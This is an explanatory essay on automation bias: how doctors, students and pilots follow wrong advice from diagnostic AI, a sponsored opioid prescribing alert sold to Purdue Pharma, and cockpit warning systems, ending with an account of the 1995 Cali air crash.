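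The influence of advice is easy to overestimate without a comparison with unaided diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) covered 260 consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. Its main suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%).

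In the other consultations, the assistant ran without showing doctors its suggestions. It was wrong 47 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of those cases (40%). Some cases evidently led doctors and the software to the same wrong diagnosis. After adjustment, displaying the wrong suggestion raised the match rate by 17 points, but the confidence interval ranges from a 3-point fall to a 37-point rise. When the assistant was on screen, doctors caught 43% of its errors, but they would probably have made most of the errors they missed even without seeing its suggestions.

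There is some evidence that early advice helps more. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Both results concern overall accuracy. Doctors who see advice first could gain more from right suggestions and lose more from wrong ones. If most suggestions were right, average accuracy would still be higher when doctors saw the advice early.

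### When the gain outweighs the harm

Most of these experiments also show that correct advice helps. With correct alerts, Lyell's students missed 8% of mistakes instead of 49%. Cusacovich's doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, after adjustment. One exception is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

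Chanda and colleagues report enough detail to compare the gain with the harm. Their physicians made 736 decisions, which divide as follows:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |

Right advice raised accuracy by about 16.1 points (g), and wrong advice lowered it by about 18.5 (h). If p is again the share of outputs that are right, the system improves accuracy overall when

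p · g > (1 − p) · h, or p > h / (g + h)

With these figures, CORA had to be right on more than 53% of questions for its advice to increase the total number of right answers. It was right on 87.5%. Physicians gave 104 more right answers where CORA was right and 17 fewer where it was wrong. The harm would cancel the gain only if losing a right answer were about six times as bad as gaining one is good. That could happen in medicine if, for example, the new errors led to dangerous treatment and the corrected ones concerned mild rashes.

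The threshold is higher in Lyell's experiment, where the software would have to be right for about two-thirds of patients to do more good than harm. If missed mistakes and wrongly omitted drugs count equally, students made about 0.56 errors per patient without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones. The harm from wrong alerts was unusually large because each time the software failed, it both missed a danger and raised a false alarm.

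Both calculations assume that people respond to errors the same way no matter how common they are. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people become worse at noticing failures as automation gets more accurate, so h may rise with p. Even so, a very accurate system can improve results when nobody checks it. If Chanda's physicians had abandoned every correct answer that CORA wrongly contradicted, their overall accuracy would still have risen from 70.8% to 78.4%.

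As in the used-car experiment, the doctors would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. In Chanda's experiment, the physicians' final accuracy was 82.6%, below CORA's 87.5%. In Spitzer's, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

### Written cases and real patients

None of the experiments put a patient at risk, and most used a few paragraphs of text in place of a patient. Doctors in a clinic can order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see how the illness develops. But they also have other patients waiting, and may give an ECG reading less thought than a volunteer gives to one of six cases in a 75-minute session. It is unclear which difference matters more, so doctors in practice could catch wrong advice more or less often than the experiments found.

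The samples are small, particularly for wrong advice. Chanda's estimate that physicians kept 65% of their right answers has a confidence interval of 51% to 78%, and the 35% for apparently supported errors could be from 17% to 53%. Many of the systems tested are also out of date. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more mistakes than current models do, and the mistakes newer models still make may be harder to spot.

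Errors were far more common in most of the experiments than they are in useful clinical software. The software's advice was wrong in 50% of cases for one group in Pakistan, 30% in Dratsch's later mammogram experiment and 36% for Cusacovich's doctors. Participants who notice several errors in an hour may become suspicious and catch more of the rest, while doctors who see one a month may not be looking for them. In the Swedish health centres, where 9% of the readings in question were wrong, doctors caught about half of the errors. Doctors in one of the hospital studies caught 85% at the same error rate, so the frequency of errors cannot be the only influence.

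In real care, other people can also catch an error later, which an experiment that ends with the diagnosis cannot measure. Of the 12 Swedish patients who started anticoagulants because of a wrong ECG reading, five later got the correct diagnosis at a follow-up visit or from the regional clinic that supervised their treatment.

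## Prescribing alerts designed to sell opioids

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records. Between July 2016 and the spring of 2019, the software displayed a "pain" alert about 230 million times. An opioid maker had paid for the alert to increase its own sales, and the drug company's marketing staff had helped design it.

The fullest account that Practice Fusion has admitted is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true when it settled a criminal case. Prosecutors referred to the drug maker only as "Pharma Co. X". Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) noted that Reuters had identified it as Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty to its part later that year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the formal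 charge against Practice Fusion, alleges more than the company admitted.

### The sale

Practice Fusion made its money from advertising and from drug companies, which paid it to create clinical decision support alerts. Its software had spread to roughly 30,000 practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013. They considered screening patients before long-term opioid treatment, partly by checking for a history of substance abuse, but dropped the idea. By 2015 Purdue was concerned that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could counteract this. The alert would promote extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones. Purdue wanted to reach patients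 who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less profitable for it.

Practice Fusion's staff forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in sales. They left the forecast out of the written proposal and explained it in person. Purdue paid $959,700 under a contract that took effect in March 2016, and acknowledged in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that the money came from the marketing funds of its three extended-release brands. The contract promised that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of any Purdue product. Practice Fusion's notes from the first design call, however, defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs.

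### What the doctor saw

The finished program had three alerts for doctors. The first was a request to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. The second was a suggestion to use a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third was an instruction to make a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

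To fill in the plan, the doctor chose from a drop-down menu. The version in the Information has ten options in alphabetical order:

- additional drugs such as creams and antispasmodics
- biofeedback
- education
- nerve stimulation and similar procedures
- non-opioid painkillers
- physical or behavioural therapy
- opioids
- "pain resolved"
- referral to a pain specialist
- surgery

The opioid entry mentioned short-acting and extended-release drugs together in brackets. Purdue's marketing staff had asked for extended-release opioids to appear as an option.

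The menu presented its treatment options as equals, contrary to medical advice, although it did not tell anyone to prescribe an opioid. In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, had published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It recommended trying other treatments first and starting with immediate-release drugs if opioids were necessary. Doctors were to consider extended-release opioids only for severe, continuous pain, in patients who had already taken immediate-release ones daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but left its recommendations out. A patient with a sprained ankle in July and a bad tooth in September could therefore trigger a menu that included extended-release opioids.

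Most of the other options came from a medical journal article about preventing opioid abuse. The article warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain and listed ways to reduce misuse, such as screening patients for addiction. The companies used its treatments, added opioids and left out these precautions.

*Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, is more sympathetic to the companies, arguing that prosecutors discounted the research behind the alert and relied on studies that suited their case. The companies had cited real research, but this does not explain why they ignored the CDC's advice on which opioid to try first.

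### Admissions and allegations

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million: a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the $959,700 it had received from Purdue, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), prosecutors would drop the criminal charges after three years if the company kept to the terms. Those terms required it to publish the documents behind the case and have an independent organisation approve any future sponsored alert. After prosecutors told Practice Fusion they were ready to charge it, the company removed every alert that a drug company had paid for.

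Practice Fusion admitted that it had sought and taken an illegal payment for an alert meant to raise sales of extended-release opioids. It did not admit the civil claims, which also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, drug companies allegedly helped choose the guidelines behind such alerts and the patients who would trigger them, and in some cases drafted the wording. Crowell & Moring point out that the public documents give no details of the thirteen, so it is unclear which drugs they promoted or whether their advice was medically sound. The civil claims also included an unrelated allegation that the company had misrepresented what its software could do to get it officially certified.

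Purdue's chairman admitted in court in November 2020 that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*). Purdue was sentenced more than five years later. The criminal penalties came to over $5 billion, but they also cover much larger offences, including marketing to doctors whom Purdue had reason to suspect of supplying the illegal market (U.S. Department of Justice, *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*). In April 2026, Mulvihill reported that a new company focused on the public good would replace Purdue within days (*OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*).

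### Whether the alert changed prescribing

Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The Statement of Facts gives neither the rates nor the difference between them. According to the Information, doctors wrote "hundreds of thousands" of these prescriptions after an alert, and the alerts caused "tens of thousands" of additional ones. Prosecutors based the second figure on the difference in rates but did not show the calculation. Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*, another law firm's summary, attributes the figure to Practice Fusion's own analysis, although the Information does not.

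Prosecutors had little need for a precise figure, because the law forbids taking payment for recommending a drug that a federal health programme may cover, whether or not any doctor then prescribes more of it.

The difference in rates does not by itself show that the alerts caused the extra prescriptions. Two of the three alerts appeared only for patients with repeated or chronic pain. A doctor with many such patients would see more alerts, but would also prescribe more opioids even if there were no alerts. It is unclear whether anyone adjusted for differences in doctors' patients and specialties, which a fair comparison would require. A Purdue marketing document from October 2016 mentions a "test group" and a "control group" of clinicians. If the companies assigned clinicians to these groups at random, the comparison would be good evidence of cause, but the charges do not describe how the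 companies formed the groups.

Practice Fusion also told Purdue in December 2016 that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alerts began. This is weak evidence too, because the extended-release share rises if doctors write fewer immediate-release prescriptions, even if they write no more extended-release ones.

While the alert was running, the share of care plans that included opioids fell from 33.1% to 20.2%, according to a poster the companies presented at a symposium. But the number of plans with opioids may still have risen, because the alert led doctors to record thousands more plans a month. The number with opioids rose if the total number of plans grew by more than 64% (33.1 ÷ 20.2 = 1.64). The poster did not separate extended-release opioids from others or count actual prescriptions.

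The alert probably increased prescribing to some extent, since it repeatedly drew doctors' attention to pain and then offered the drug. The prosecutors' estimate of tens of thousands is plausible, but nobody tested it at trial.

### Small effects across many displays

If N is the number of times an alert appears and d is the average increase in the chance of a prescription each time, the number of extra prescriptions is

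N · d

Suppose the alert led to one extra prescription for every thousand displays. It would have had no effect on doctors' behavior 99.9% of the time, but 230 million displays would still have produced 230,000 extra prescriptions. The table compares this figure with the lowest and highest numbers that "tens of thousands" could mean. The last column divides each figure by the 97,000 clinicians who had received the alert by the end of November 2016.

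| Displays per extra prescription | Extra prescriptions | Average per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (illustration only) | 230,000 | 2.4 |
| 2,300 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| 23,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

The prosecutors' estimate implies that the average clinician wrote at most about one extra prescription in nearly three years. The true average is probably lower, because more clinicians must have joined after November 2016.

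The 230 million displays include all three alerts, but only the third led to the menu, so these figures understate the effect of each menu. In some places the Information gives the 230 million as patient visits instead of alerts. This is probably a slip, because the alert appeared in 21 million visits in about its first five months, and at that pace it would have reached only about 140 million by April 2019.

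Hospital doctors override most medication alerts, and they followed this one far less often than usual. If following it means prescribing an extended-release opioid, doctors did so on fewer than one display in 200, and most of those prescriptions would have happened anyway. A hospital manager who saw that rate might conclude that doctors were ignoring the alert and that it was harmless.

The alert could still be profitable for Purdue. Practice Fusion forecast that each extra patient would bring in roughly $3,000 to $4,100 in sales, so about 240 to 315 patients would have brought in as much as Purdue paid. That is no more than one patient for every 300 clinicians who saw the alert. Practice Fusion made the forecast while trying to sell the alert, and it counted revenue rather than profit, but even several times as many patients would have been a tiny share of those clinicians' patients.

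The alerts were designed to sell one kind of drug, so each gave the same small push towards prescribing it, and the effects added up. By contrast, a fault that made software suggest too strong a drug for some patients and too weak a drug for others could harm both groups without changing total sales.

### What a doctor could have checked

A doctor who saw the third alert had most of what a meaningful intervention requires. The doctor could examine the patient, choose any option on the menu and look up the CDC guideline. Purdue's leading extended-release opioid was also officially labelled only for severe pain that other treatments could not control. A careful doctor could therefore have avoided an unsuitable prescription, whatever the menu offered.

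Doctors would have found it much harder to notice that the alert favoured a sponsor. Opioids are a treatment for pain, so nothing on the menu was false, and the alphabetical order looked impartial. The contract also tied the alert to a federal quality measure, under which doctors document a follow-up plan for patients in pain. The alert was faulty because of what the companies had left out, such as the advice to start with immediate-release drugs. A doctor who assumed that the software would show any important precaution could easily make an omission error.

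Practice Fusion proposed "unbranded" messages, and the published documents do not mention any on-screen notice naming Purdue. In 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that sponsored influence on clinical decisions had legal implications, and contrasted it with a marketing banner. Doctors can recognise a banner as advertising and discount it, but they had no such reason to distrust an alert that looked like the others in their records software.

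A suspicious doctor could not have measured the alert's influence either, because someone who wrote one extra prescription in three years could not know which one it was. Reviewers who read the charts, as in the studies of overridden alerts, might find unsuitable prescriptions but could not tell which of them the doctor would have written anyway. The catch rate is of little use here because it depends on identifying particular outputs as wrong, and the menu could be reasonable for each patient the doctor saw that day and still shift prescribing across the country.

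Detecting that shift would have required records from many practices, which Practice Fusion had, and ideally the alert would have been switched off in some of them at random. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* against Purdue alleges that in June 2016 a Purdue physician who was worried about the project's commercial aim had the analysis plan changed so that it would no longer measure switches to extended-release opioids, but left the alerts unchanged. Practice Fusion still showed Purdue charts of these prescriptions at a meeting in December. A Purdue lawyer there considered pausing the alert because it had not had a proper legal review, but it stayed in use for more than two more years.

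## Experiments with false cockpit warnings and unreliable aids

Doctors who used Practice Fusion's menu had little chance of noticing that it favoured a sponsor. In psychologists' experiments on cockpit automation, errors were much easier to notice because other instruments in view contradicted the wrong warning or instruction. Participants still followed most of the wrong instructions, and nearly all the professional pilots who received a false fire warning acted on it.

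### A false engine fire

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes an experiment with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. One display belonged to EICAS, the system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew to faults, and the researchers programmed it to announce an engine fire when there was none. While the pilots were preparing for the flights, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire.

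Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine in response to the false fire warning, although they had the instruments to check it. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some pilots who shut down the engine believed they had checked the fire warning. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) reports that pilots "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and justified the shutdown, although the simulator had shown none of them. She calls this phantom memory, and it appeared again in a 2001 study of air crews. Mosier thinks experience can contribute to it, because experienced pilots may see what they expect to see.

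Phantom memories weaken any evidence that depends on recall. If an interviewer had asked these pilots whether they had looked for other signs of fire, the pilots would have said yes and believed it. Clinicians explaining an override and drivers describing an accident could make the same mistake.

The fire experiment can show that the warning influenced pilots without a comparison group, because pilots don't shut down a healthy engine for no reason. A comparison group is needed in situations where some pilots would act even without the machine's prompting. Aviation Today describes a separate experiment in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the equipment changed the decision for about half of the crews.

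### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago and one of Mosier's co-authors, used a simpler task to compare people with and without an aid. *Automation*, her final report on the research for NASA, describes 80 undergraduates who each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to use a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for their aircraft, press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watch four gauges. If one gauge entered its red zone, they had to press that gauge's button, and if three entered their red zones together, they had to press a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded.

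Each student faced 100 events. For half the students, a computer aid announced events and recommended a response. It gave a correct directive for 88 events, stayed silent for six and gave a wrong directive for another six, such as announcing that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always right. Afterwards they all recalled that the gauges were accurate.

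| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events noticed | 59% | 97% |
| Wrong directives rejected | 35% | – |
| Other 88 events answered correctly | 94% | 82% |
| All 100 events answered correctly | 89% | 84% |

The first row comes from averages of 2.44 misses out of six with the aid and 0.18 without it. Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even a wrong one. The discussion in Skitka's report gives 65% for the students with the aid, which does not match their average. This is probably a mistake, because 65% is the share of wrong directives they obeyed (3.92 of six).

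Individual students differed widely from the overall catch rates of 59% for omissions and 35% for wrong directives. Of the 39 students whose responses to wrong directives Skitka analysed, nine (23.1%) obeyed all six, another nine obeyed five, and only one rejected them all.

These students were able to intervene meaningfully, because the gauges gave them independent information, they had up to ten seconds, and nobody had told them to defer to the aid. They still carried out 65% of the wrong directives, along with about 94% of the correct ones, for an overall follow rate of 92.5%. They did use the gauges to some extent, since they caught 35% of the errors and overriding at random at the same overall rate would have caught only 7.5%.

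### Whether it was reasonable to trust the aid

Students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses overall, against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If all events matter equally, the formula used for clinical advice, p > h / (g + h), implies that an aid right less than about 80% of the time would have done more harm than good, assuming the students responded to each kind of error in the same way.

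This supports an objection to the idea of automation bias. Because people have limited attention, following a machine that is nearly always right may be sensible. A student who obeyed every directive and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, almost exactly the students' average. The students caught some of the aid's errors by checking for themselves, but they also failed to respond correctly to about five events that the aid had announced correctly.

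The objection would be stronger if the students had spent the attention they saved on something useful. But they were no better at the joystick task than students without the aid, and they found the work just as difficult. They also underestimated the aid, judging on average that 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. Someone who believes that nearly one directive in five is wrong has good reason to check the gauge before pressing the button. But the students were earning course credit, and pressing the wrong button harmed nobody, so they had little reason to make the effort.

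Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives obeyed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka concludes the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this appears to reverse the signs in her table. The correlation could arise because distrust makes people check, or because people who check find more errors and therefore give a higher estimate.

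For the pilots, the case for obeying a warning depends on what each mistake would cost. If r is the chance that a warning is right, M the harm from ignoring a true one and W the harm from obeying a false one, obeying is better when

r · M > (1 − r) · W, or r > W / (M + W)

If ignoring a real engine fire is 99 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot should obey a fire warning whenever the chance of a fire is above 1%. Shutting down an engine on a doubtful warning may therefore be prudent.

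This defence does not fit what the pilots said. They thought that without other signs of fire it would be safer to keep the engine running. Those with phantom memories remembered having confirmation, so they did not describe gambling on an unconfirmed warning either. The value of r can also change after the warning appears. A pilot who checks the other indicators and finds them all normal has much less reason to believe there is a fire, and checking does little harm unless the situation leaves no time for it.

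### Failing to look or failing to believe

A person who obeys a wrong directive may never have looked at the instruments that contradicted it, or may have seen them and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. Skitka calls the first explanation short-circuited analysis and the second discounting. They need different remedies, because drawing attention to a gauge does not help someone who has already read and dismissed it.

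Skitka gave students written scenarios in which they could not overlook the contrary evidence. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. After a loud bang and a smell of smoke, the computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students had to choose which engine to turn off in each of 18 versions, which varied how often the computer and the gauges were each right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

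Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and divided about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Individual students did have leanings, and the most common average scores were about +0.33 and −0.33, which correspond to following the computer in 12 or 6 of the 18 choices.

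Two further scenarios, with 69 and 61 other students, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. One concerned a car that might be overheating and the other a nuclear reactor. In each, one source recommended stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. In the reactor scenario, students followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and followed the gauges in about 69% when they recommended one. They preferred to act whichever source recommended it, and more strongly when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood but showed no such preference in a dangerous one.

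Skitka concludes that people who obey wrong directives usually fail to look at the gauges. This is plausible, because students who had both readings in front of them did not discount the gauges. But the scenarios also gave them exact reliability figures and time to compare them, which a cockpit does not. A preference for action over inaction may also explain some of the obedience in the simulator, where wrong directives generally told people to do something when the gauges called for no action or a different one.

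Phantom memories suggest a third possibility, that people look at an instrument but see what the warning has led them to expect. The written scenarios could not have revealed this, because Skitka confirmed that the students understood both readings before they chose.

Some evidence suggests that pilots respond to conflicting information once they notice it. Mosier summarises a 2007 experiment in which pilots diagnosed faults from cockpit information. When the information conflicted, they took longer, looked at more of it and rechecked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. This fits the view that the main difficulty is getting people to look at the available information.

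Students in Skitka's first experiment may also have treated the aid as a colleague responsible for watching the gauges. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). Skitka compares this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

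### Steady reliability and attention

How closely people watch a machine depends on the pattern of its failures as well as their number. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others. The researchers called this complacency and described their results as the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance.

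People who only had to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied. Complacency in this experiment appeared when other work competed for attention and people had no reason to look back at the machine, so it was not just a matter of trusting the machine too much. Skitka's students were in a similar position, since the joystick task needed their attention throughout every flight.

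Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later proposed a model that explains both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. A busy person pays less attention to a task that a machine usually handles well. If nothing bad follows, the person gains confidence and pays even less attention to it. Noticing a failure reverses this for a while. But people learn only from the failures they notice, so a missed error that causes no visible harm may seem to them like another success.

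In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested an imperfect aid in a simulation where people steered drones clear of collisions. They note that in earlier research, false alarms and misses had unequal effects on whether people acted on a warning and whether they relied on the lack of one. It was unclear whether this was because one kind of error is easier to notice or because the two affect trust differently. Either could help explain why hospital prescribers dismiss most of their alerts after seeing many useless ones, while the pilots acted on a single false fire message.

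### From the laboratory to the cockpit

Most of the detailed figures come from students who had practised for about ten minutes, and experts may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine experiments with AI tools that found automation bias with four that did not. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that matched their real work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other experiments, such as online workers paid to finish quickly, had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

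The fire experiment is the best reply to this objection, because professional pilots were doing a familiar job and still acted on the warning. But a fire warning is dramatic and calls for a quick response, so the experiment doesn't show that pilots would accept a wrong fuel calculation as readily. Experience also only partly protected radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

The students in Skitka's experiment received 234 wrong directives in total, six each, and obeyed about 153. The spread of their scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 75% for the share they obeyed, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result. Comparisons between individuals are less reliable because, with only six directives each, a student who obeyed four may not differ much from one who obeyed three.

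A more serious difference is how often the machines failed. Skitka's aid went wrong on 12 events in about 67 minutes, or once every five or six minutes. A real warning system that failed so often would not stay in service. The complacency experiment suggests that people monitor a consistently reliable system less, so the students may have caught more errors than they would have with a better aid. However, pilots might examine a very rare false warning more closely because it is unusual.

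A simulator also puts nobody in danger. In a real aircraft, fear of a crash could make a pilot check more carefully or act on a fire warning faster. The formula for obeying a warning does not determine which would happen in general, because danger makes it worse both to ignore a real fire and to shut down a healthy engine.

Newer experiments have found the same kind of error at very different rates. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, made their own identification before seeing an AI system's recommendation. Both groups switched to wrong advice in fewer than 10% of cases. Skitka's students obeyed wrong directives far more often, but they had not given an answer first and were doing several tasks at once. The 2026 experiment also measured only commission errors, so it does not show whether people would have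 missed a problem that the AI failed to report.

### What reduced the errors

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies at once. She recruited 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The task was the same as before except that it had four flights instead of eight, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Some crews learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

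| Training | Wrong directives obeyed, of six | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 | 36% |
| Told they must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| Taught about the errors and told to check | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the training about errors made a statistically significant difference, and crews who received it still obeyed more than two in five wrong directives. They received the training just before the task, so the benefit might fade over months of work. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, or 31%.

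The "Verify" prompt appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it didn't show people when a check was worth making. They may have stopped noticing it, as clinicians do with alerts that appear too often. This could explain why the prompt failed even if people obey wrong directives because they do not look.

Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in how often they obeyed wrong directives. If each person had independently obeyed 54% of them, the average in this experiment, and either could stop the other, a pair would have obeyed only about 29%, or 1.8 out of six. The co-pilots were supposed to help monitor the instruments, but Skitka also gave them 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Both people also saw the same directives, so they could easily make the same mistake. A companion study of professional pilots working in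 pairs also found automation bias, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt more accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have led them to check more, or careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. The experiment therefore gives airlines little reason to expect that telling pilots they are accountable will change their behavior.

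Skitka proposed changing the display so that operators have to consult more than one source before deciding and the aid does not distract them from the other instruments. Mosier also criticises cockpit displays, because designers often present a simple picture and leave the underlying data hidden or spread across several screens. A pilot who doubts a warning may have to search for evidence against it, which takes time and knowledge of how the systems work.

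A much larger experiment supports making checks easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. A cockpit display that puts the relevant engine readings beside a fire warning would make the warning easier to check, but would only help if the readings did not come from the same faulty sensor.

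## Accidents in which crews left the automation unchecked

Real crews have made errors like those in the simulators, with much worse results. Official investigators reconstructed in detail three accidents involving such errors, two with airliners and one with a cruise ship. In all three, an automatic system was steering or controlling the engines, so the crew would have had to step in to prevent the accident.

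### The wrong beacon at Cali

American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, American Airlines Flight 965* (1996), the official report by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, rules out any fault in the aircraft.

The flight had left Miami almost two hours late. When the Cali controller offered a straight-in approach to a different runway, the pilots took four seconds to accept. They then had to find the right chart, program the new approach and descend quickly, all within a few minutes. The approach began at a radio beacon called Tulua and passed another, Rozo, near the runway.

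The chart marked Rozo with the letter R, so one of the pilots typed R into the flight management system. The computer listed 12 beacons with that letter, nearest first, but Rozo was not among them. Colombia had assigned R to both Rozo and Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, and the database could not use the same identifier for both, so the company that compiled it had filed Romeo under R, because Bogotá is the larger city, and Rozo under its full name. The pilots did not know this, and one chose the first beacon on the list, which was Romeo, 132 miles from Cali. The skiers who ended up in Plagne instead of La Plagne made the same kind of error.

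The crew could have noticed the error before the aircraft turned. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line on the map display pointed east-northeast, although Cali lay to the south. The airline's rules required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change of course, but the pilot who selected Romeo did neither. Listening to the beacon's identification signal would not have helped, because both beacons transmitted R in Morse code on the same frequency.

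The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending. The first officer soon asked where they were, nearly two and a half minutes before the ground-proximity warning sounded. The captain kept searching the computer for Tulua, which was already behind them. It was missing from the display because he had entered a direct course to Cali, which made the computer drop every point along the way. The map display did not show mountains, and it was too dark to see them.

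The pilots then turned right, back towards the runway, without stopping the descent. They had flown east for a minute, so high ground now lay between them and the airport. The warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The first officer applied full power and pulled up almost at once, but neither pilot retracted the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend. According to an initial study, the aircraft might have cleared the trees if they had retracted them.

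This was a miss under the definition of the catch rate, because the aircraft had already followed the wrong selection. The crew realised fairly quickly that something was wrong, but by then they could no longer safely undo the turn. They could have gained time by climbing, and Aeronautica Civil lists their failure to abandon the approach among the probable causes.

The controller was the only other person who might have noticed. He had no radar, so he knew the aircraft's position only from what the pilots told him. Some of the captain's requests made no sense to him. He told investigators that he would have said so to Spanish-speaking pilots, but that his English was too limited to question this crew.

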